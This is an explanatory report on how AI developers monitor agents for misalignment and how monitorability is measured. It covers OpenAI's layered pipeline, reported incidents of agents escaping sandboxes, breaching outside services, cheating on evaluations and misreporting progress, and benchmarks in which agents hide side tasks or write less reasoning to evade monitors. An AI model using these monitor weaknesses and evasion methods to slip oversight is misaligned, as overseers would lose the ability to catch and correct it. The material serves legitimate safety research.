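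A sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, also prevents actions, but without judging them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company's mix of safeguards changes over a model's life. During training, when the company knows least about a model's intentions, it relies on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains broader access in deployment, its alignment and system-level controls matter more. The company added monitoring to most deployments after concluding that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

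### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of such a pipeline. The pipeline has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

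The random sample is much better at finding repeated behaviour than single events. Suppose the probes miss some behaviour that occurs in 100 separate runs, and the sample picks runs independently. About five of the 100 will reach the reviewer, and the chance that none does is below 1%. If the behaviour occurs only once, the sample has a one-in-twenty chance of including it. OpenAI can therefore use the sample to discover kinds of behaviour that its probes miss, but the sample would probably miss a single serious act.

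Reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip layer 0 and go straight to the reviewer, so a probe error cannot keep these trajectories from the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes the bypass to the sensitivity of the probes.

Layer 1 is the AI reviewer that reads an agent's recent activity for signs of misconduct, including attempts to manipulate evaluations. As Diario TI notes, it works with the same context the agent had when it acted, which helps it judge whether the agent had permission. It checks frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checking these workloads at least every 30 minutes.

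If the reviewer flags something, layer 2 passes the case to an investigating agent, which can read the monitored agent's wider history, look up what an evaluation was for, and write and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as unauthorised access to a system. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. An agent misreporting its progress might be relevant only to the alignment investigator.

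Layer 3 applies to sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other system records and information from past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. This is the layer that can detect a mismatch between the transcript and what the computer did. For other workloads, the layer 2 security investigator can alert responders directly.

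OpenAI's high-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, but only where paging is turned on. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison of the three companies, reports that outside frontier training, pages go out only during working hours, and that paging is off for internal Codex traffic. These limits are partly due to false alarms. Codex runs bypass the probes and go straight to a full model review, but because paging is off, a serious finding may wait until somebody looks.

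For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. For selected outside customers, it runs an adapted version of this monitoring that does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI staff. Where the product supports it, that version can pause a conversation and give the user information to review.

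### A replay and a live detection

OpenAI tested the system on the incident that had prompted it. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox and later broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. When OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to interrupt the agents before they reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

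These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. In July, by contrast, OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations. Its technical report dates the detection of suspicious activity to 19 July, eleven days after the agents began reaching the internet.

A replay is weaker evidence than a live detection. The engineers who strengthened the monitors already knew how this incident unfolded, and an agent in a recording can't change its behaviour in response to being watched. One replayed incident also doesn't show how many false alarms would have needed the security team's attention that day, or test whether people would have judged the alert to be serious.

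OpenAI's history gives some reason to worry about that last step. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent exchanging messages with others and gaining disallowed internet access. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation run, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that an internal service was compromised and took it offline. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how significant the agents' communications were. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the breach of Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

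Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In the table's terms, the June failure occurred at the human decision stage, after detection and escalation had worked. The July response addressed the damaged service but not the agents' behavior. An earlier alert would have helped only if its recipients had interpreted it differently, which they might have done if an investigating agent had already assembled the evidence.

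The September case is better evidence for the monitors because they caught it in real time. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been offline, in an incident involving DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the team could investigate while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

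In this case the alert quickly led to a decision, but it came after the model had already got online, so the monitor limited the incident without preventing it. These figures also come from the company itself, and one success doesn't show how often the monitor works. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much misconduct its earlier monitor missed in open-ended real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

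### Monitoring at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic described its approach in an August 2026 risk report, with data up to 15 July. According to Diario TI's summary, an automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact. A separate monitor searches training data for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended), and Anthropic says it does not train its models against that monitor. The company also says most high-risk internal use happens where it can be monitored, but gives no percentages.

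Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of part of its traffic. If a behaviour occurred in 100 of those runs, the sample would have about an 18% chance of including at least one of them, compared with over 99% at OpenAI's rate of 5%. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Human review at Anthropic has also been slow. Its staff get through roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security. On 9 October the company disclosed several kinds of unintended action by its models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The model sent the report on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Review that late could not have stopped the report from reaching the police. Anthropic has since cut live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents such actions without waiting for a monitor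 to detect them.

METR reviewed the August risk report and concluded in October that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards. It noted reduced coverage in some areas and human reviews that lagged by days. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had also examined OpenAI's earlier monitoring system and estimated that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. In both cases the company under review could remove confidential material before publication.

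Google DeepMind's roadmap of 18 June treats agents as potential insider threats, like employees with access to a company's systems. It proposes measuring monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. The company reports that a prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks asynchronously and became the basis for a live monitor of its Gemini Spark agent. Most of the flagged events turned out to be misunderstandings or overeagerness, with no sign of adversarial intent. This matters for how alerts are worded, because a responder who expects sabotage may handle an overeager agent badly. DeepMind has not specified which measures it has deployed, and Diario TI found no published outside review of its system.

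OpenAI has used a frontier reasoning model as a monitor, while Anthropic uses models weaker than the ones they monitor. A stronger monitor should understand more of what an agent is doing, but it may share the agent's faults, particularly if both come from the same training process. A weaker monitor may be easier to trust but also to fool. monika_j and Hobbhahn want outside evaluators to separately examine the claim that developers can trust their monitors, because those monitors often come from the developers' own internal models.

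### Reviewers who start from the agent's account

Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI analyzed what surrounds the monitor: the people who review code, the order of events and the policies that govern both. They used three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants for finding accidents in which every part works as designed. They applied these methods to a generic AI developer, modeled on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

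Timing is one of the main problems they found. Anthropic and OpenAI review internal coding sessions after they end, and at OpenAI the result arrives about 30 minutes later. By then, a colleague may have approved the agent's code and merged it into the main codebase. In that case, Help Net Security reports, the risk score only gives notice after the fact. In the shop's case, the monitor might be right about the test but alert the developer only after the wrong tax calculation had gone live. Holding each merge until the review finishes would solve this for code, but it would delay merges by about half an hour.

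A new model widens the gap between the agent's behavior and the monitor's rules. The behavior changes as soon as the model is deployed, but the monitor applies rules written for the previous model until someone updates them.

Automated reviewers may share the human tendency to accept an agent's stated intent. In one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the chain of thought and about 50% without it, according to Diario TI. The monitor probably accepted the reasoning's justifications for the actions. This conflicts with OpenAI's finding that monitors generally do better with the reasoning than without it. A single incident doesn't overturn that result, but it suggests that a monitor could judge the actions alone first, then again with the reasoning, and send cases where the verdicts differ to a closer review. This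 would roughly double the cost of the step.

Other weaknesses build up through decisions that each look sensible. Staff grant one more exception to an agent's permissions, or remove a monitoring rule because it has never caught anything. The number of proposed code changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Because the study relies on public descriptions, it can show that these pressures exist but not how much they have affected any one company. One of its methods also assumes that people are doing their best under pressure, which doesn't apply to an agent that is deliberately working around its controls.

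The researchers found no named person or team in the public record with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. One named role can approve temporary use before an audit is complete, but they found no role responsible for withdrawing that approval. Companies may have settled this internally. If they haven't, an alert can pass through every automated layer and reach someone who doesn't know whether they are allowed to stop the run.

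## How monitorability is measured

How far a developer can rely on a monitor depends on how many bad runs it misses and how many good ones it flags. To estimate these error rates, researchers need to know which runs were bad. In ordinary use nobody knows this, because a bad run that the monitor missed looks just like a good one. Researchers therefore build test runs that they know in advance to be good or bad, or can classify without the monitor. Much of the disagreement about these tests is over whether the runs have been classified correctly.

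### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 100 are bad. Its monitor flags 90% of the bad runs (its true positive rate) and 1% of the good ones (its false positive rate). It raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 good runs), so under 1% of its 10,089 alerts are real.

Accuracy, the share of all runs that the monitor judges correctly, does not show this. The monitor in the example is 99.0% accurate, but a monitor that never flags anything would score higher, at 99.99%, because it is wrong only about the 100 bad runs.

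The people who read the alerts care more about precision, the share of alerts that are real. Precision depends on how common bad runs are. If one run in ten were bad, about 91% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. If one run in 10,000 were bad, the monitor could flag only about one good run in 11,000 for half its alerts to be real. A second review raises precision a lot. If every alert went to another reviewer with the same error rates and independent mistakes, 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones would remain. Two language models reading the same trajectory will probably share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

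*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested whether human and AI auditors could find sabotage that researchers had planted in records of research work. At the human auditors' error rates, too, most of the transcripts they flagged would be false alarms if sabotage were rare. On the sabotaged transcripts, people proposed 64 fixes that matched a planted problem and 195 that did not. They were only slightly more confident in the fixes that matched, so a reader could not have relied on their confidence to pick out the real cases.

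OpenAI scores monitorability with a metric called g-mean², named for the squared geometric mean. In its basic form, it is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of good runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged). The monitor in the example scores 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags at random has an expected score of at most 0.25.

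Because g-mean² does not depend on how common bad runs are, researchers can compare scores from tests with different proportions of bad runs, but a company cannot use the score to predict how many false alerts it will get. G-mean² also weights the two error rates equally. A monitor that catches 99% of bad runs and flags 10% of good ones also scores 0.89, but in the example it would raise 99,990 false alerts instead of 9,999.

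### Tests with a checkable output or a known solution

The suite OpenAI published in December 2025 contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Its three designs differ in how the researchers establish the right answer.

Researchers can use outcome-property evaluations when they can directly check some property of the agent's output. In the impossible coding tasks, for example, an agent has to pass tests that no honest solution should pass, perhaps because the code would have to be implausibly short. If the code passes anyway, the agent presumably cheated, and researchers check whether the monitor noticed. Of the three designs, this one comes closest to catching misconduct like that in the online shop's trajectory.

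The result depends on the assumption that the task is impossible. The researchers set the limit by reducing the length or running time of a reference solution, but a skilled model may find a much shorter solution than the reference. If a monitor correctly clears that run, the test wrongly counts it as a missed case of cheating. With a stricter limit, such as 20 characters for a whole program, a model may reasonably conclude that the number is a typo and openly correct it, and reviewers could disagree about whether that is cheating.

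The monitor and the program that grades its output may also use different criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, gives a lower score than GPT-5 Thinking's in an environment called Anti-Scheming. When staff read the disputed cases, they found that the monitor flagged anything suspicious, while the grader counted only the particular failure that the task was about. Flagging other suspicious behaviour therefore lowered the monitor's score. OpenAI concluded that much of the fall probably came from the test, and it dropped Anti-Scheming from future reports until it can fix the environment. That conclusion may well be right, but it comes from the company whose model scored worse. The model's reasoning in this environment had also become much shorter, which could make the model harder to monitor regardless of any flaw in the test.

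Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One environment takes problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Experts list the possible routes to the answer, and the monitor tries to detect which steps the model took. If the answer is correct, the model must have followed one of the listed routes. These evaluations don't depend on misbehaviour, so they work on a model that never cheats.

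A model that found a new route and explained it clearly would look unmonitorable, because its steps would not be on the experts' list. Wrong answers are hard to use as evidence that the model didn't take a listed route, since it may have tried one and made a mistake. The design therefore produces many cases in which the model certainly used a listed route and few in which it certainly didn't, which makes false alarms hard to measure. Experts also need a lot of time to write the lists.

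In a process test, a monitor that can solve the problem itself might guess the agent's route from the question. If it supplies too much of the solution from its own knowledge, the test reveals little about how readable the agent is. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still treats some reliance on shared knowledge as legitimate. It distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is how accurately a chain of thought describes the computation that produced the answer. If an agent doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, its account is not completely faithful, but a monitor that knows some arithmetic can still follow it. The paper measures monitorability partly for this reason, and partly because checking faithfulness directly would require knowing what the model computed, which is hard or impossible.

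### Tests that change the input

An intervention evaluation tests whether a monitor can tell why a model acted as it did, by comparing runs that differ in one feature of the input. For example, one environment adds hints about the answers to difficult science questions. If the model gives the hinted answer much more often with the hint than without it, the hint must have caused some of those answers. The monitor then has to find signs of that influence in the model's reasoning.

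*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which adopts OpenAI's metric, explains that nobody can tell whether the hint caused a particular answer or the model would have given it anyway. Individual runs therefore can't be labeled, so the metric uses rates across runs.

Suppose researchers ask a model a question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with one, and it gives the hinted answer 20 times and 80 times, respectively. The difference, 60 percentage points, is the total effect of the hint. About 20 of the 80 answers would have appeared without the hint, so at least 60 of them, or 75%, are due to it. A good monitor should flag at least that share. If it flags 48 of the 80, or 60%, its adjusted true positive rate is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. The full formula, given in *OwlSight* (2026), caps this rate at 1, so flagging more than 75% doesn't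 raise the score.

The metric also uses a true negative rate, which combines two kinds of negatives. Suppose the monitor correctly clears 98 of the 100 runs without the hint, and 18 of the 20 runs where the model saw the hint but gave another answer. The two rates are 0.98 and 0.90, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.94. The final score is 0.80 × 0.94, or 0.75.

Keeping the two rates separate matters because runs without a hint are easy to clear. Suppose another monitor raises an alarm almost every time it sees a hint, and so clears only 4 of those 20 runs. Its clearance rate across all 120 negatives would still be 85%, but the geometric mean of its separate rates would be only 44%. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gives this reason for using the geometric mean.

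*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the adjusted true positive rate can overstate how many of the relevant cases a monitor catches. In the example, the monitor flagged 48 of the 80 runs with the hinted answer. Assuming the hint never puts the model off that answer, it caused 60 of the 80, and the other 20 would have happened anyway, but nobody knows which runs belong to which group. If all 48 flagged runs were among the 60, the monitor caught 80% of the relevant cases. If they included all 20 of the others, it caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%. OpenAI's metric uses the higher figure. More runs would not close the gap, which disappears only if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

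This matters most when developers train a model to be easier to monitor. Training might teach the model to mention every hint, even those that made no difference. Its score could then rise without the monitor catching any more of the cases where a hint did make a difference. *Learning to Be Monitored* therefore calculates a second score from the lower figure to check whether an apparent improvement remains.

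MonitorBench, another benchmark, uses only the same adjusted true positive rate, according to the formula in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), so a monitor that flagged every run would get the maximum score. Leaving out the true negative rate does no harm when false alarms are rare. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values tilt their answers, both true negative rates were close to 1 for every model, so nearly all the variation in g-mean² came from the true positive term. The researchers had to measure the true negative rates to know this.

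#### Small effects and noise

A hint with a small effect makes the test too easy. If it raises the share of runs that give the hinted answer from 40% to 42%, only one in 21 of those answers is demonstrably due to the hint, so a monitor needs to flag only one in 21 to get a perfect true positive rate. Small effects may also be due to chance. OpenAI originally kept every question with a measured effect above zero, but about half of the measurements will be above zero even when the hint does nothing.

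Guan and colleagues have since tightened the rule. They run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, then use 18 runs from each group to decide whether the question qualifies and the other 12 to calculate the score. A question qualifies only if the effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance). Using separate runs keeps a chance result that gets a question accepted from also exaggerating its effect in the score. They report a result only when at least 10% of the questions qualify.

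The new rule changed one of the original findings. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), monitorability had appeared to fall late in a reinforcement learning run, as it would if the model had learned to hide what it was doing. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified from about step 600 onward to report a score. Guan and colleagues attribute the apparent fall to noise, and their reading of individual runs supports this, because many of the late wrong answers were not the ones the hint suggested. The correction removes evidence of a decline but doesn't show that monitorability held up, since there is no longer a reliable score for that period.

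The filter also makes it hard to compare models. A hint that changes one model's answer may not change another's, so their scores can come from different questions, and sometimes from very few. Stronger hints would let more questions through but would be even less like what an agent encounters in ordinary work.

A hint can also affect the reasoning without visibly affecting the answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored poorly on Memory, an environment that tests whether a stored memory biases the model's answer. In many of the disputed runs, the reasoning referred openly to the memory and seemed to use it, and the monitor flagged this. But the grader judged the final answer unbiased, so each flag counted as a false alarm. OpenAI thinks this is probably a flaw in the test and dropped Memory as well, although it could not rule out that the model had exaggerated its use of the memory.

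Even a flawless intervention test would usually measure how openly a model discloses harmless influences. A model that readily discloses that it followed a professor's hint might be less likely to disclose a plan to disable its monitor.

### What OpenAI's suite found

In almost every setting OpenAI tested, monitors did better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions. *Value Leakage* found the same advantage using OpenAI's metric. Scores were much lower for every model when the monitor saw only the response meant for the user.

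Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs to check whether this kind of training made the reasoning less informative. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI notes that evidence from only two runs does not rule out a decline with much more training. Some evidence from 2026 is less reassuring.

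OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The company trained a series of models whose pretraining compute (the computing power used in the first and largest stage of training) varied by a factor of 100. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks and compared them at equal ability on mathematics, science and coding tests. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning could stay in the activations.

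A developer could therefore gain monitorability by running a smaller model for longer. This takes extra computing or slightly lowers ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI's estimate of the tax is rough. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's results were noticeably out of line with the rest. The comparison also leaves out the extra time users would wait, and the ability tests were close to what the models had trained on.

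OpenAI improved the monitor's verdicts by letting it reason longer and by questioning the agent after it had finished, for example by asking whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way or done something sketchy. The agent could still see its earlier reasoning and wrote a new chain of thought before replying. Monitors that read this new reasoning did better, especially when the agent's original reasoning was short. Monitors that saw only the reply improved less, which suggests that the new reasoning revealed more than the reply did. A company could keep the extra computation small by asking such questions only about runs that already look suspicious. OpenAI tried only a few wordings and calls the results preliminary.

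The suite covers a limited set of behaviours, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Outside developers can't reproduce the full suite because Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets in April 2026 but held back tests that use private or restricted data. A score on the public portion is therefore not directly comparable with one from the full suite. OpenAI has committed to reporting results for its future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring the chain of thought remains important to its safety strategy.

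### Agents told to hide a second task

In January 2026 METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, a prototype that pits agents against monitors. Each agent receives a main task and a side task, and must complete the side task without alerting a monitor that knows only about the main one. The six main tasks include finding a vote count on Wikipedia and getting another language model to reveal a secret. The nine side tasks, which include copying a line of text into a file and installing a software package with a known security hole, would take a person between about ten seconds and two hours each.

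The monitor reads the transcript and estimates the probability that the agent was pursuing something other than its assigned task. For each pair of agent and monitor, METR sets the alert threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of the runs in which the agent had no side task. Because the false alarm rate is then the same for every monitor, METR can compare monitors by how many of the runs with a side task they catch.

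Monitors caught, on average, 52% of the side tasks that GPT-5 completed successfully at its high reasoning setting when they couldn't see its reasoning, and 80% when they could. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72% and 78%. The gain may have been smaller for Claude because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, but there was also less room for improvement because monitors already caught Claude so often from its actions. These figures reflect a correction METR made in July 2026. It had previously reported 30% and 88% for GPT-5, so the correction reduced the apparent benefit of seeing the reasoning from 58 percentage points to 28.

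Models capable of longer tasks were better at both evading monitors and monitoring. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the agent tended to be more likely to evade it the more the agent's ability exceeded the monitor's.

METR read the transcripts to see how the monitors failed. In one run, OpenAI's o3-pro was trying to extract a secret from another model, and its hidden task was to copy the phrase "password is ladybird dragon slug" into a file. It first tried the phrase as a password and then noted it in the file as a candidate, and every monitor judged this innocent. Such skill was rare. Most agents were clumsy, and some announced the hidden task in their messages. But monitors fairly often noticed an odd action and then excused it. For example, GPT-4o saw an agent run a tool that searches a computer for security weaknesses, and reasoned that this might be part of looking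 for the secret.

The results are still rough. METR set the 5% threshold using about 120 innocent runs, so only about six of them determined where it fell, and in the worst cases the uncertainty in the final figure spanned about 50 percentage points. When a transcript was too long for the monitor to read, METR counted the run as one the monitor had judged innocent. This affected 23% of the runs given to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its score partly reflects how much text it can take in. Some side tasks were also unfair tests of the monitors, because an agent could solve a puzzle entirely in its hidden reasoning and leave only a number in a notes file, which no reader could be expected to recognise. METR wants future versions to test separately whether an agent can act unnoticed and whether it can compute something without showing its work.

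METR did not train or coach the agents to hide well, so a more practised agent might get past the same monitors more often. In November 2026, UK AISI reported that the choice of attack policy (how the attacker in a test behaves) can make evaluations of monitors misleading and undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

### Comparing monitors on the same examples

Researchers can compare monitors fairly by giving them all the same material. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,505 pairs of responses, one good and one bad for the same task, and had 22 language models judge them. The bad responses include breaches of safety rules or permissions, sycophancy or bias, and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in how the work is checked). Many are single answers or pieces of code, so the benchmark covers more than agent trajectories.

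The best monitor missed under 10% of the bad responses and the worst missed about 70%. Monitors that missed fewer bad responses tended to flag more of the good ones, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates across the 22 models. Yang and colleagues also tried requiring monitors to quote evidence whenever they flagged a response. For breaches of safety rules, this reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because alarming text is easy to quote even when it is harmless. It helped little with detecting sycophancy, which often can't be shown by quoting a single sentence.

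They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as a monitor. After training on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on that kind of misconduct fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. However, it now missed 86% of specification gaming in code. A version trained on sycophancy missed little misconduct of any kind, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of good responses. Even a version trained on the full collection of 153,581 examples missed 70% of a type of specification gaming absent from its training data, compared with 49% for the original model. King and colleagues' attack detectors had the same weakness.

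Some of the benchmark's labels are questionable. Yang and colleagues labelled a response sycophantic if the model had answered correctly without a misleading cue and then gave the cued wrong answer when the cue was present. But a model's answer can change at random between attempts, so some of these responses may be ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's intervention metric avoids labelling single responses for this reason. For specification gaming, the researchers kept only cases on which two experts agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the borderline cases, where real monitors probably have the most trouble.

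### How early the alert comes

All these scores give a monitor as much credit for an alert after the last step as for one in time to stop the agent. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) proposes the early intervention rate to measure timing. This is the share of detected bad runs in which the monitor's first alert comes at the step where the violation begins or within the next three steps. An alert before the violation earns no credit, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong.

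Calculating the rate requires knowing exactly when each run went bad. Felicia and colleagues catalogued 127 incident patterns and had language models write pairs of coding runs based on them. Both runs in a pair have the same task, but in one the agent departs from it at a known step, for example by leaking data or creating a hidden account. Security engineers reviewed every run. The main comparison used 108 bad and 108 good runs from incident patterns not used to develop the detectors.

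| Detector | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| 23 kinds of policy rule | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 |
| Text patterns, with the language model for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 |

The text patterns caught 86% of bad runs, nearly as many as the language model, but their timing was no better than picking a step at random, which would score 0.24. On average they raised the alarm five steps before the violation, in response to harmless code, so their detection rate alone makes them look far more useful than they are.

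The rate leaves out bad runs that the monitor misses, so a monitor that promptly caught just one bad run in a hundred would score a perfect 1. Multiplying the rate by the share of bad runs the monitor catches corrects this. The language model then scores about 0.85 and the text patterns about 0.20.

The combined detector's low score isn't an argument against monitoring in stages, because the detector could treat a confident text-pattern match as final. False alarms from those matches therefore skipped the closer review they would get in OpenAI's pipeline.

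StepShield also shows how much precision depends on the share of runs that are bad. If 8.1% of runs were bad, as in the project's larger collection, 60% of the language model's alerts would be real, compared with 9% for the text patterns. If one run in 10,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 0.2% of the language model's alerts would be real.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-matching monitors as a class are unsuited to live oversight, but two rule-based detectors are thin evidence for that. The runs also all involved code and, as the researchers acknowledge, were tidier than real logs. The scoring rule gives no credit for early alerts, which works badly for monitors that read reasoning. The shop's agent wrote down its plan at step 4 and changed the test at step 5. If the violation begins at step 5, a monitor that flagged the plan would get no credit, even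 though it gave the shop an extra step in which to stop the agent.

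## What makes agents easier or harder to monitor

Reasoning text is informative either because the task is too hard for the model to do without it (necessity) or because the model tends to write it anyway (propensity). Two of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), show that necessity is much more reliable than propensity.

In one test, Astra had to solve a hard maths problem during ordinary programming work without a monitor noticing. OpenAI chose problems that take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output to solve. A monitor that saw all of Astra's reasoning and actions caught it every time.

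In the other test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a honeypot, a decoy system that exists to be attacked. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. Then OpenAI added a message that such a monitor was watching, without asking Astra to avoid it. Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught far fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning text at all. Astra needed to write out the maths, but it had only been in the habit of writing out the attack. (A monitor that also saw the tool calls still caught every attack.)

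A model may write little of its reasoning even when no monitor is mentioned. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some of the models that cheated in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated, because models control how much they write before each action.

Even when an agent writes out its reasoning, it may leave out what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. These figures may understate how informative the written reasoning is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape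 the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures.

### Stronger models and different architectures

A stronger model can get further with a problem before it needs to write anything. Researchers call this its no-CoT capability. They measure it by making the model answer immediately, without reasoning text, and finding how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. On competition mathematics, UK AISI estimated this time in September 2026 at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

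The Institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems had appeared in the model's training data. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider variety of tasks and found a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes and possibly anything from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

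As this capability grows, fewer tasks will require a model to write out its reasoning. It is uncertain how far the maths figure applies to misconduct, since stealing data over many tool calls takes different skills from solving a competition problem. However, METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that more capable models were also better monitors.

Architecture can reduce the need for text even if the model is no larger. The necessity argument assumes that information passes once through a fixed stack of layers for each token. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a calculation with 400 dependent steps must pass through written tokens at least three times before the answer. A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers repeatedly before writing each token. With four passes per token, all 400 steps could happen before it writes anything.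 Real models don't divide their work this neatly, but repeated passes clearly reduce the need for written steps. Korbak and colleagues warned about architectures that reason without words because they feared this change.

### Reinforcement learning and model-written data

Reinforcement learning can make reasoning harder for a model to disguise. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026), a summary of research with several universities, reports that a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, became less able to change its reasoning on request as it trained on maths. This ability fell by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's earlier study of two large training runs found no lasting fall in monitorability.

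The effect depends on what the training rewards. In another part of its hint research, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. This training also changed the models' reasoning. Exame reports that they often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention using the hint.

Training a model on chains of thought written by other models raises a different problem. People usually trust a chain of thought because it wasn't supervised, but a model that learns to imitate finished reasoning has had its chain of thought supervised indirectly. It might copy a terse style, or write tidy explanations that have little to do with how it reaches its answers. It might also become easier to read if the examples are explicit and complete. We know less about how large these effects are than about how they arise. OpenAI lists data sources among the changes that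 could weaken monitorability, along with training procedures and continued scaling.

### How long the model reasons

Longer reasoning generally gives a monitor more evidence, and it is also harder for a model to control. OpenAI ran its standard monitorability suite on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra without instructing either model to hide anything. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower at most reasoning lengths. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often, and most of the drop in monitorability from Sol to Astra came from Astra writing less.

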